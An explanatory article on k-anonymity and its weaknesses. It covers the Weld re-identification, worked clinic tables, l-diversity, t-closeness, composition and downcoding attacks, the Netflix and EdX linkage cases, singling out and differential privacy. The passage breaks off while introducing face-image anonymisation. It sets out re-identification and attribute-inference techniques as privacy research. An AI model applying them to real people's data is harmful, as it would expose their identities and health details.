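# k-anonymity and its limits against machine-learning recognition of personal attributes

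## What k-anonymity guarantees about a released table

k-anonymity is a criterion for sharing records about people once their names are gone. A table satisfies it when every record looks the same as at least k−1 others on the fields that an outsider could use to find someone, such as age, sex and postcode. The number k is therefore the size of the smallest crowd in which anybody in the table can hide. The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney, in *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (1998), proposed the criterion, and Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, gave it the form that most later work uses. Researchers have since carried the idea from tables to photographs of faces and to the data on which machine-learning models train. There it meets a problem of a different kind, because a model may predict a person's sex, health, origin or beliefs without any need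 to find out who the person is. The criterion came out of an older and narrower worry, that somebody would put the names back.

### Records without names

Hospitals pass patient files to researchers, and insurers sell claims data to industry. In the 1990s the usual precaution was to delete names, addresses and telephone numbers first. Samarati and Sweeney criticized the common belief that "if the data looks anonymous, it is anonymous".

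The Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, acted on that belief. It held data on about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, with nearly one hundred fields per medical encounter. It gave a copy of the data to researchers and sold another to industry. The data had no names but still included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter registration list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. The insurance data also included ZIP code, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could use these fields to match names to diagnoses. Sweeney looked for William Weld, then the governor, who lived in Cambridge. Six people on the voter list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his five-digit ZIP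 code.

Of the 54,805 voters on the list, 12% had a unique birth date. 29% were unique on birth date and sex, 69% on birth date and five-digit ZIP code, and 97% on birth date and full postal code. Sweeney calculated from 1990 census summaries that 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, were probably unique on five-digit ZIP code, sex and birth date. Philippe Golle later estimated the share at about 63%.

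The Weld case shaped American health-privacy law, but the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, objects to the way people retell it. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's nearly 100,000 residents. Weld was the only man on the list with his birth date and ZIP code, but an unregistered neighbour could have shared both. Barth-Jones estimates the risk from the number of men of Weld's age in that ZIP code. With n such men, the chance that none of the others has Weld's birthday is (364/365)^(n−1). The 2000 census counted 174 of them, which gives 62%, and a lower count of 150 gives 66%. By this estimate, the match had about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

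The calculation understates the chance that Sweeney's match was correct, because it counts every man of that age, including the registered voters she could already rule out. By Barth-Jones's figures, about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the voter list. If the same share held for men of fifty, some 60 unknown candidates remained, and the formula gives about an 85% chance that the match was correct. Barth-Jones's general point still holds, since a record that is unique in a list may not be unique in the population, and attackers rarely have a complete register of the population.

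More important for what follows, Barth-Jones also points out that a reader could have identified Weld's record in the insurance data from press reports, without any voter list. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and the press reported the hospital, the tests, his discharge the next day and the diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones concedes that precise birth dates and ZIP codes put too many people at risk. He credits the case with leading to the American rules of 2003, which allow only the year of birth and, generally, the first three digits of the ZIP code.

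### The definition

The argument over Weld depends on how many people in the outside world match a record. A hospital cannot count them because it does not know what other files exist or what they contain. Sweeney had earlier described a protection called k-map, which requires each released record to match at least k people in the outside world. The data holder can check k-anonymity, a special case of k-map, using only the released table.

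To apply k-anonymity, the data holder classifies the table's columns and removes explicit identifiers such as names and social security numbers. A quasi-identifier is a field or set of fields that does not name a person but that an outsider can match with other data to identify one. The statistician Tore Dalenius introduced the term in 1986. Sweeney defines it using two mappings, one from people to their rows and one from rows back to people. A set of columns is a quasi-identifier if, for at least one person, applying both mappings with only those columns visible returns the same person. A sensitive attribute is a fact that the release should not reveal about any particular person, such as a diagnosis. Records that have the same values for all quasi-identifiers form an equivalence class.

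Let T be a table, QI its quasi-identifier, and t[QI] the values of row t in the QI columns. T satisfies k-anonymity if and only if every row t has the same values t[QI] as at least k − 1 other rows of T. The 1998 paper allows a table to have several quasi-identifiers, each of which must meet this condition, while the 2002 paper uses only one.

k-anonymity is a property of a table, but the data holder wants a guarantee about people. Samarati and Sweeney state that aim as a separate requirement, that every combination of quasi-identifier values should match at least k individuals, and show how k-anonymity meets it. If each row belongs to a different person, k rows with the same quasi-identifier values represent k people, so at least k people in the world match those values. If the quasi-identifier also includes every released field that outsiders hold in combination, an attacker has no other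 field with which to narrow down the k people.

### From a raw table to a 2-anonymous one

An invented clinic wants to release these ten records, with age, postcode and sex as quasi-identifiers and diagnosis as the sensitive attribute.

| Row | Age | Postcode | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 1011 | F | asthma |
| 2 | 36 | 1012 | F | diabetes |
| 3 | 38 | 1011 | F | migraine |
| 4 | 45 | 1024 | F | diabetes |
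| 5 | 47 | 1025 | F | influenza |
| 6 | 52 | 1024 | M | hypertension |
| 7 | 57 | 1025 | M | hypertension |
| 8 | 61 | 1012 | M | asthma |
| 9 | 64 | 1011 | M | depression |
| 10 | 89 | 1025 | M | Parkinson's disease |

All ages differ, so every row is alone in its group and the table is only 1-anonymous. The clinic can use generalisation, which replaces a value with a less precise one, and suppression, which removes a row. In Samarati and Sweeney's version, each column has several levels of precision (exact age, ten-year band, wider band), and the data holder makes the whole column coarser one level at a time.

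Step 1 turns ages into ten-year bands, which makes rows 1 and 3 match. Step 2 drops the last digit of the postcode, which leaves four groups of two or three matching rows. Row 10 still matches no other row, so step 3 deletes it.

| Row | After step 1 | Group size | After step 2 | Group size | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39, 1011, F | 2 | 30–39, 101x, F | 3 | asthma |
| 2 | 30–39, 1012, F | 1 | 30–39, 101x, F | 3 | diabetes |
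| 3 | 30–39, 1011, F | 2 | 30–39, 101x, F | 3 | migraine |
| 4 | 40–49, 1024, F | 1 | 40–49, 102x, F | 2 | diabetes |
| 5 | 40–49, 1025, F | 1 | 40–49, 102x, F | 2 | influenza |
| 6 | 50–59, 1024, M | 1 | 50–59, 102x, M | 2 | hypertension |
| 7 | 50–59, 1025, M | 1 | 50–59, 102x, M | 2 | hypertension |
| 8 | 60–69, 1012, M | 1 | 60–69, 101x, M | 2 | asthma |
| 9 | 60–69, 1011, M | 1 | 60–69, 101x, M | 2 | depression |
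| 10 | 80–89, 1025, M | 1 | 80–89, 102x, M | 1 | deleted in step 3 |

The release consists of the step 2 values and the diagnoses of rows 1 to 9. It is 2-anonymous, because its smallest groups have two members.

The clinic could have kept row 10 by generalising ages further, to "under 50" and "50 and over". The man of 89 would then have joined rows 6 and 7, but everyone's age would have been less precise for the sake of one patient. Samarati and Sweeney give a similar example with eleven patients. Ten of them fall into pairs once birth dates are reduced to birth years. The last, a widow whose ZIP code no other patient shares, matches none of them, and to keep her record the holder has to coarsen almost every column. They therefore let the holder set a maximum number of deletions and prefer deletion to further generalisation up to that limit.

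They also give a test for whether a holder has blurred more than necessary. The number of rungs climbed in each column is written as a vector, here [1, 1, 0] for age, postcode and sex. A solution is minimal if no vector made by lowering one or more of its numbers also reaches k within the deletion limit. With one deletion allowed, [1, 1, 0] is minimal, because [1, 0, 0] would force the clinic to delete eight rows and [0, 1, 0] all ten. A table can have several minimal solutions, and the choice among them depends on what the recipient wants to study. Finding the best one is NP-hard under many reasonable definitions of "best", as Damien Desfontaines notes in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, so in practice software approximates it. Barth-Jones warns that k-anonymity methods can also distort the relations between variables, often without the analyst noticing.

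### What an attacker can and cannot do

If an attacker knows a person's values on the listed quasi-identifiers and has no other relevant information, matching those values against the table yields either no record or at least k records. The attacker cannot tell which of the matching records is the right one, so a random guess has at most a 1/k chance of being correct, and less if the group is larger than k. A neighbour who knows that a man of 57 from postcode 1025 attended the clinic finds two matching rows and has a one in two chance of picking his. For the woman of 36, the chance is one in three. These figures assume the attacker knows the person is in the table. Otherwise, the candidates also include people outside the table who share those values, and the chance of a correct match is lower.

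k-anonymity protects against direct matching with known outside sources, but Sweeney writes that it does not guarantee that "individuals cannot be identified" by other inferences. The protection against matching also holds only under conditions that a real release can easily break.

The guarantee assumes that each person has only one row. The Massachusetts data had one entry per medical encounter, so a patient with two visits would appear twice with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code. Those two rows would satisfy the definition for k = 2 even though both belong to the same patient. A data holder has to merge each person's rows or count distinct people instead of rows.

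The guarantee depends on choosing the right quasi-identifiers, the condition that the Weld case tests most. Generalising birth date, ZIP code and sex would have prevented linkage to the voter list, but not identification by a newspaper reader who knew the date of the governor's hospital stay. Visit date was also released, and a list drawn up with voter registers in mind would not have included it. Samarati and Sweeney admit that the data holder cannot foresee every source, and mention pharmacy records, survey responses and membership lists. Sweeney leaves the remaining risk to policies and contracts. Barth-Jones aims his second point at the legend of the voter list, but it also exposes the criterion's weakest assumption.

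The holder must also release the table only once, or coordinate later releases with the first. Sweeney illustrates the risk with two 2-anonymous versions of one medical table. One gives a white man's birth year as 1964 and hides the last digit of his ZIP code. The other gives the full ZIP code, 02138, but only the decade of his birth. Both list his complaint, "short of breath", which no other white patient has, so anyone can join the two rows and recover his exact birth year and ZIP code. The same can happen when a holder adds new patients and publishes again. Sweeney recommends building every later release on the first, or treating all columns already published as quasi-identifiers. Keeping the rows in the same order across versions can also reveal people's identities, so the holder should shuffle them.

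### Identity, attributes and membership

An attacker can still learn from a table that meets all these conditions. Identity disclosure happens when the attacker finds out which record belongs to a given person. Attribute disclosure happens when the attacker learns a sensitive attribute of the person, with or without finding the record. Membership disclosure happens when the attacker learns that the person is in the data, which can be damaging by itself. For example, everyone in a drug trial may have the disease that the drug treats.

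The definition of k-anonymity covers only identity disclosure. Its formula counts rows that agree on QI and does not include the sensitive column. If the clinic replaced all nine diagnoses with "hypertension", the release would still be 2-anonymous. A group can share one sensitive value, as rows 6 and 7 do in the small table, so the neighbour of the 57-year-old man learns his diagnosis without knowing which of the two rows is his.

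K-anonymity also does not guarantee that a person's presence in the table stays hidden. It requires a minimum number of matching rows, but it does not require that more people match in the population than in the table. If only two men in their fifties live in the area 102x and the table has two rows for such men, the neighbour can infer that both were patients.

European regulators have drafted separate tests for these dangers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July, and the consultation on it ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The tests cover whether a record is unique in the data, whether someone can link it to other data about the same person, and whether someone can draw a specific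 and meaningful inference about an individual. Data that passes all three counts as anonymous, and a failure calls for further analysis. One example in the draft is a count of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. The count contains no individual records, but someone who knows that a person is in the data, and knows those three facts about them, may be able to infer the diagnosis. In another example, certain attributes in a supposedly anonymous dataset reveal that a person called Alex belongs to a rowing club.

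### Thresholds in use in 2026

Minimum group sizes are still common. Under the rule described in ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), researchers who use US Medicare data may not report any count from 1 to 10, or figures from which a reader could derive one. In the largest new case, the European Commission ordered Google on 16 July 2026 to share search records with rival search engines. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists k-anonymity as one of the safeguards. Each user must be in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and query language, and 95% of users will be in groups of 29,000 or more. The minimum applies only to these three fields, and other filters cover the text of the query. Desfontaines, who was paid to advise the Commission, explains in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* (2026)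 that the technical measures are designed to protect against realistic attackers, with some risk left to contracts and yearly audits. Google has appealed and calls the anonymisation insufficient, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

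## How the guarantee fails in tables, and the criteria meant to repair it

The neighbour in the clinic example learned the 57-year-old man's diagnosis because k-anonymity sets no condition on the sensitive column. The first repairs added such a condition. Other failures remain even when the values in that column vary, because they come from how and how often the holder publishes data.

### A shared diagnosis and an outside fact

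Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call the neighbour's inference a homogeneity attack and estimate how often chance alone would allow it. They take 60,000 records with a sensitive attribute that has three values and is unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. A 5-anonymous version has about 12,000 groups of five. If the three values are equally common, all five rows of a group share the same value with probability 3 × (1/3)^5, or 1 in 81, which makes about 148 uniform groups and exposes 740 people. Real tables usually have fewer and larger groups, as they concede, but one value is also often much more common than the rest, which makes uniform groups more likely.

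Groups with mixed diagnoses are vulnerable to the background-knowledge attack, in which an attacker uses outside facts to rule out some of the values. Of the two women in their forties from 102x, one has diabetes and the other has influenza. A colleague who knows that the 47-year-old is not diabetic can conclude that she has influenza.

The outside fact can also be a statistic. In an example from *ℓ-Diversity*, a 21-year-old Japanese patient falls into a group of four, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection. Heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so an acquaintance concludes that she almost certainly has the infection. The general formula for the attacker's belief in diagnosis s is

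belief(s) = n_s · r_s / Σ n_u · r_u,

where the sum runs over all diagnoses u. Here n_s is the number of records in the group with diagnosis s. The ratio r_s compares how common s is among people with exactly this person's characteristics with how common it is among everyone whom the blurred values describe. Suppose heart disease is a tenth as common among young Japanese women as among all the people who fit the group, and viral infection equally common. The belief in the infection is then 2 / (2 + 0.2), or 91%, where a plain count of the rows gives 50%.

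### l-diversity

*ℓ-Diversity* proposes a repair that requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" sensitive values. The simplest version, distinct l-diversity, requires at least l different values. The clinic's release fails even for l = 2, because the two men in one group both have hypertension.

The clinic could meet the criterion by using the wider age bands it had rejected, which put the 89-year-old man in a group with the two men who have hypertension. Every group would then have at least two diagnoses.

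| Group | Diagnoses | Distinct values | Diversity by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, 101x, F | asthma, diabetes, migraine | 3 | 3.0 |
| Under 50, 102x, F | diabetes, influenza | 2 | 2.0 |
| 50 and over, 102x, M | hypertension, hypertension, Parkinson's disease | 2 | 1.9 |
| 50 and over, 101x, M | asthma, depression | 2 | 2.0 |

The neighbour can still infer almost as much as before. Two of the three men in the third group have hypertension, and Parkinson's disease is much rarer at 57 than among all men over 50, so the formula above puts the neighbour's belief in hypertension well above two thirds.

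Entropy l-diversity is stricter because it also considers how evenly the values are spread. If p_s is the share of a group's records with value s, the group passes when −Σ p_s log p_s ≥ log l. A group with l equally common values meets the condition exactly, while a group with l unevenly spread values does not meet it. The last column of the table gives the largest l that each group satisfies. The third group reaches only 1.9, so the table is 2-diverse by distinct values but not by entropy. Even the repaired hospital table in *ℓ-Diversity*, with three diagnoses in every group of four, is only 2.8-diverse by entropy, because one diagnosis occurs twice in each group.

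The clinic can pass the entropy test for l = 2 by dropping another digit of the postcode, but the recipient can then no longer compare the two districts. This leaves two groups of five, women under 50 and men of 50 and over, each with four diagnoses and an entropy diversity of 3.8.

The criterion is attractive because the data holder does not have to guess what an attacker knows. If a group has l well-represented values, an attacker needs l − 1 damaging facts about a person to rule out every value but the true one. When l = 2, one such fact is enough, and the 47-year-old woman's colleague has it.

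l-diversity treats sensitive values as labels that are either the same or different, and Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, show two ways to exploit this. Their skewness attack uses a virus test that is positive for 1% of 10,000 people. A group with equal numbers of positive and negative results is as diverse as a two-valued attribute allows. Yet each member of it now appears to have a 50% chance of infection, against 1% for the population. A group of 49 positives and one negative even has exactly the same diversity as a group of 49 negatives and one positive. The criterion can also cost a great deal for nothing. Nobody minds belonging to a group that is entirely negative, but 2-diversity forbids such groups, so the table can have at most 100 groups, one for each positive result.

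A similarity attack exploits groups whose sensitive values are different but close in meaning. A group with gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but everyone in it has a stomach disease. Li and colleagues looked for such groups in 30,162 American census records, using occupation as the sensitive attribute and sorting its 14 values into three families of related jobs. Of the 21 minimal tables that satisfied entropy 2-diversity, 13 had at least one group whose occupations all belonged to a single family. One table revealed the job family for 916 records.

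### t-closeness

Both attacks work because sensitive values are distributed differently in a group than in the whole table. Li and colleagues' criterion, t-closeness, limits that difference. A group satisfies it if the distance between the sensitive attribute's distribution in the group and its distribution in the whole table is at most a threshold t. The table satisfies it if every group does.

Li and colleagues justify comparing each group with the whole table by separating what an observer learns into two steps. The observer first learns Q, the distribution of the sensitive attribute in the whole table, which changes their beliefs about the population. Li and colleagues do not limit this gain, because publishing any version of the table reveals Q. The observer then finds a particular person's group, which changes their belief about that person from Q to P, the distribution within the group.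 The threshold t limits this second change.

They measure the distance with the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If all diagnoses count as equally far apart, the formula reduces to

D[P, Q] = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

In the clinic's full table of ten, asthma, diabetes and hypertension each have a share of 0.2, and the other four diagnoses 0.1 each. In the group of two women, diabetes and influenza exceed these shares by 0.3 and 0.4, so the group's distance is 0.7. The two groups of five each have a distance of 0.4. Li and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2. Without deleting rows, the clinic can get under 0.2 only by putting all ten patients into one group, which reduces the release to a list of diagnoses with no link to age, sex or postcode.

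For numbers, the distance between two values depends on how many steps lie between them in order. With m possible values and r_i = p_i − q_i,

D[P, Q] = (|r_1| + |r_1 + r_2| + … + |r_1 + … + r_(m−1)|) / (m − 1).

Li and colleagues use a table of nine people whose salaries run from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000. A group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is at a distance of 0.375 from the salary distribution of the whole table, and a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 is at 0.167. Both groups contain three different salaries, so they are equally diverse, but the first has a larger distance because being in it reveals that a person is badly paid.

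t-closeness does nothing about identity disclosure, so Li and colleagues recommend using it together with k-anonymity. They also admit that a given t has no fixed meaning. A shift from 1% to 11% and a shift from 40% to 50% both have a distance of 0.1, although the first multiplies a person's apparent risk by eleven. For a rare and stigmatising disease, a threshold that looks strict may permit exactly the inference that matters. The clinic's case exposes the deeper difficulty. A researcher wants the relation between age and illness, and the same relation allows a neighbour to guess one man's illness. The parameter t sets how much of it either of them gets.

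### Two releases about the same people

l-diversity and t-closeness, like k-anonymity, are conditions on one table. Sweeney's remedy for repeated releases, which is to coordinate each one with the last, presupposes a holder who knows what is already public.

Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) dropped that assumption in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, which considers organisations that independently publish data about overlapping populations. Suppose the woman of 36 in the clinic's release also visits a hospital for the same illness, and the hospital publishes its own 4-anonymous table. The illnesses in her group are asthma, diabetes and migraine in the clinic's table, and anaemia, diabetes, gallstones and a fracture in the hospital's. Anyone who knows her age, her postcode and that she made both visits can infer that she has diabetes, because it is the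 only illness on both lists. Each table still meets its own guarantee, and neither organisation could have found the problem from its own data.

This intersection attack works only if each group lists exact sensitive values and the attacker can find a person's group. Methods based on k-anonymity normally publish sensitive values unchanged, and the attacker can usually find the group by matching the blurred fields. Even when the software replaces those fields with the group's average, choosing the nearest average identified the right group for about 70% of people in Ganta and colleagues' census data.

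They tested the attack on two census databases, Adult with 30,162 people and IPUMS with 70,187. From each they drew two samples that shared 5,000 people, and anonymised the samples separately. The seven quasi-identifiers included age, education and country of birth, and the sensitive attribute was occupation. At k = 5, the attack narrowed the possible occupations to one for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. It narrowed them to four or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. IPUMS has 247 occupation codes against 14 in Adult, and two groups are less likely to share a value by chance when there are many values and they are well spread.

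These rates assume that the attacker knows that the person is in both samples, knows all seven fields and always finds the right group. They fall as k rises, because larger groups have more values in common. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness also lowered the rates but left considerable exposure, because the overlap between two diverse lists of values may not be diverse. Another drawback of the added criteria was that they made groups much larger. In IPUMS at k = 10, the average group had about 45 people under k-anonymity alone, about 450 with l = 5 and about 1,300 with t = 0.4. Ganta and colleagues do not call the remaining exposure a flaw in the criteria, which were never meant for independent releases. However, a hospital cannot stop other organisations from publishing data about its patients.

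### Undoing the blur

A holder who is unsure what outsiders know can, as a precaution, treat every column as a quasi-identifier, including diagnosis. All records in a group are then identical in every field, and because no separate sensitive column remains, l-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity. Defenders of this approach had assumed that such a table was safe. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) set out to refute this with downcoding, an attack that recovers some of the blurred detail from the released table itself.

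Good anonymisation software blurs data no more than it must, and this can let a reader undo the blurring. Cohen calls such software minimal if no record it releases could be more precise without breaking k-anonymity. Suppose two patients' released records match in every field, with the postcode given as 102x, in a district that contains only the postcodes 1024 and 1025. If both patients lived in 1024, a minimal program would have printed 1024, and the same holds for 1025. One patient must therefore live in each, so a reader can restore the missing digits. The two records then differ, and the table is no longer 2-anonymous.

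Cohen extends this to larger groups with a constructed example of 100 records in ten well-separated clusters, at k = 10. Nine records in ten have values close to the centre of their cluster in every column, and one in ten has values spread ten times as widely. The program can report a value as being in a narrow band around the centre, in the rest of the cluster's range, or anywhere in the whole range. About half of the widely spread values fall in the narrow band.

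A group of exactly ten records may include one whose values are widely spread. In each column, the program must report the whole range if that record lies outside the band, but otherwise need not go beyond the band. An attacker who knows the scheme can therefore infer that the other nine records lie inside the band in every column, and that the odd one lies outside it in exactly the columns blurred to the whole range. With enough columns, almost nobody else in the population would fit that pattern.

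Cohen proves that for any k, if the number of columns grows faster than the logarithm of the number of records, there are data distributions and blurring schemes for which every minimal program is vulnerable to this attack. The attacker sharpens a constant fraction of all records, each in at least three eighths of its columns, with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows. For k up to 15, Cohen's lower bound on the share of vulnerable clusters is about one in thirty. A second construction, which Cohen describes as more contrived, lets the attacker sharpen every column of every record with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

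Cohen proved that such data exist but did not try downcoding on a real table. The theorem applies to programs that may blur different rows to different degrees, whereas the clinic coarsens whole columns. It also requires strict minimality, which, as far as Cohen knows, none of the free anonymisation packages guarantees. The theorem does refute the claim that labelling every column a quasi-identifier is enough by itself. According to Cohen, whether anyone could downcode an actual published table was an open question in 2022.

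### Too many columns

Cohen's test on real data used linkage, an older kind of attack, against a table that experts had prepared carefully. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students in 16 courses on their online platform EdX, after making them 5-anonymous to comply with the American law on student records. They had protected each of 17 sets of quasi-identifiers separately. One set was the list of courses a student had joined, and each of the others combined sex, year of birth and country with enrolment and the number of forum posts in a single course.

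An acquaintance or classmate may know fields from several sets. When Cohen combined all 17, 33,925 students, or 7.1%, were unique. Some were unique only because of missing answers, since a student who had left out a birth year might match several people. Cohen found that 9,125 students would be unique whatever the missing values were. Even by their list of courses alone, for which the publishers had claimed k = 5, 245 students were unique. Cohen suspects that later steps deleted rows and so shrank groups that had already met the k = 5 requirement.

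The publishers had also left certificates and level of education out of every set, although students post both on LinkedIn. Cohen used a $119.95 subscription to search there for 135 students whose certificates, with at most one further fact, made them unique, and found three. Each had enrolled in a course and not finished it, which an employer could learn in the same way. Cohen was 90 to 95% confident in each match but could not confirm any, because the university's ethics board had forbidden contact with the students. The yield was low, but the search was manual and limited to visible profiles, and 333 students with certificates were exposed to the same inference. Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

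The EdX publishers had an arithmetical problem that no choice of sets could have solved. Sixteen yes-or-no columns allow 65,536 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million, more than there were students. As columns are added, almost everyone ends up with a unique combination, and the data holder can form groups only by blurring nearly everything. Charu Aggarwal made this argument against k-anonymity in 2005.

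Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) examines the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, which Netflix, then a film rental service, had published without names for a competition to improve its recommendations. Each film is a column, and each subscriber has rated only a few of the thousands available. Most ratings in such data are for unpopular films, so keeping only the popular columns would discard most of the data. For the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the set was similar.

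In Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on Netflix data, the attacker knows a few of a person's ratings and their approximate dates. A program scores every record by how well it matches those facts, then checks whether the best score stands out enough to count as a match. Two to eight ratings were enough to identify a record, even if the dates were off by up to 14 days and a few of the facts were false. Using public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, Narayanan and Shmatikov found the Netflix records of known users and inferred their apparent political preferences.

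Netflix had not formed groups, so the case is not a breach of k-anonymity, but it shows why groups would not have helped. Hundreds of subscribers share any ordinary rating, so no single film is a quasi-identifier. Yet a handful of films identifies almost anyone, and the handful differs for each person. K-anonymity requires the data holder to sort the columns into identifying and sensitive ones beforehand, which is impossible here.

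### Singling out as a theorem

European law treats a person as identifiable if someone can single them out, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, does not define singling out. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) defines part of the concept mathematically. In its model, an attacker sees a release and writes a description, which isolates someone if exactly one record in the original data fits it.

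An attacker can single out a person by chance, without looking at any data. Among 365 randomly chosen people, for example, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one with probability 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37%. Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success rate with the chance rate for descriptions that are equally rare in the population. For n people and a description that fits a random person with probability w, the chance rate is n·w·(1 − w)^(n−1), which is close to zero if w is tiny. A release method is secure against what they call predicate singling out if no attacker can use very rare descriptions to isolate people noticeably more often than chance.

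k-anonymity fails the test. To keep the data useful, an anonymiser describes each group as precisely as it can, and in a table with many columns that description may fit almost no one except the k people in the group. The attacker then adds a condition that about one in k of the people who fit would meet, such as a birthday in a certain stretch of the year. The result fits exactly one of the k with probability (1 − 1/k)^(k−1). That is 50% for k = 2, 41% for k = 5 and about 37% for large k, while the chance rate is practically zero. Raising k does not push the attacker's success below 37%. Cohen and Nissim state that the same holds for l-diversity and t-closeness.

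This contradicts the Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board. In 2014 it concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, and that differential privacy "may not". The theorem is still limited, because the attacker isolates a record without knowing whose it is and cannot tell which of many attempts succeeded. Cohen's downcoding paper strengthens the result by turning the constructed examples into attacks that almost always isolate many records at once.

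*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes security against predicate singling out as necessary but not sufficient for privacy. Cohen and Nissim's own results support this. A single exact count passes the test, but an attacker with enough exact counts, each of which passes on its own, can isolate someone almost with certainty.

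### Differential privacy

Most of these attacks exploit something that the finished table does not show, such as a second release or the rule by which the program chose what to blur. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, places its condition on the program. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

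Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from M's random choices. The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the output. δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a result that would appear 20% of the time without a patient's true record can appear at most 22.1% of the time with it.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have hypertension. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the clinic can add random noise from a symmetric, sharply peaked Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the published number is off by 2 on average. An error of that size would make a count of 2 among ten patients useless but would be negligible in a count of 2,000 among ten thousand.

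Nobody can check this property from the output alone, because a published "3" may come from a noisy procedure or from an exact count. By contrast, anyone can verify k-anonymity by counting rows, but a table that passes may have come from any program. Cohen remarks that it is easy to write programs whose output is always k-anonymous and reveals the original data completely.

Because the limit applies to the procedure, it holds whatever other information an attacker has. As Ganta and colleagues put it, someone who sees the output draws nearly the same conclusions whether or not a given person's data was included, whatever their outside knowledge. The two hospitals could publish independently and their limits would add up, so two releases at ε = 0.5 would together give at most ε = 1. Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy with suitable parameters also prevents predicate singling out.

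Apart from the noise, the drawback is that the recipient no longer gets a row for each real person, the feature that attracts analysts to k-anonymous tables. The definition also allows conclusions that would follow without the person's record. If a noisy statistic shows that most men of 57 in the district have hypertension, the neighbour can infer that a particular man of that age there probably has it, even if he never attended the clinic.

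### The defence of k-anonymity

Defenders of k-anonymity have responded to most of these criticisms. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed attacks on health data in 2011 and objected that the attacked datasets had not followed existing standards, so the attacks showed nothing about properly prepared data. Others argued that re-identification takes rare skills, and that the law requires protection only against means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

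Cohen chose the EdX data to meet the first objection, since statisticians and lawyers had supervised it under a federal privacy law and documented their methods. The LinkedIn search also did not take much skill. But the EdX table had dozens of columns and was open to anyone. The defence is stronger for a table with a few coarse fields, released to known recipients under contract. Such a table can have large groups with little loss of precision, and neither Narayanan and Shmatikov's argument from sparse data nor Cohen's downcoding theorem, which needs many columns, applies to it. Google's planned release of search records takes this form for the three fields that its minimum group size covers.

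Larger groups also make accidental homogeneity very rare. With three equally common diagnoses, the chance that a whole group shares one falls from 1 in 81 at k = 5 to 1 in 19,683 at k = 10. Larger groups do not help when the records agree because nearly everyone of that age in that district has the illness. The clinic's table has three quasi-identifiers, as few as a useful table can have, and it still revealed the 57-year-old man's diagnosis. A contract can forbid the recipient to match the table against other files, but a recipient who is the man's neighbour already knows enough to find his group without them.

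## k-anonymity for face images: averaging k similar faces

The holder of a table can point to the fields that identify people, but in a photograph of a face the same pixels show who someone is, whether they are a man or a woman, and sometimes whether they are ill. Newton, Sweeney and Malin applied k-anonymity to faces in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003), and a journal version followed in 2005. They wanted the owners of surveillance cameras to be able to share footage without letting recipients track everyone in it. The threat was a recogniser, a model that predicts identity or attributes from an image. The one they considered looked for the best match for a face in a set of known faces.

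### The definition for images

Newton and colleagues treat a face image as a list of grey values, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Software first crops and rotates the photographs so that the eyes fall in roughly the same place, which makes pixel-by-pixel comparison meaningful. Their images were 99 pixels wide and 134 high, so each face was a list of 13,266 numbers. The distance between two faces is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

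The original set H must be person-specific, meaning each image shows one person and no two images show the same person. A function f turns H into a released set of the same size, counting duplicates. The released set is k-anonymous over H if every released face relates to at least k faces in H. In practice, each released face appears at least k times. Every pixel belongs to the quasi-identifier, so l-diversity has no sensitive column to protect, although viewers can still see a person's sex and approximate age in the picture.

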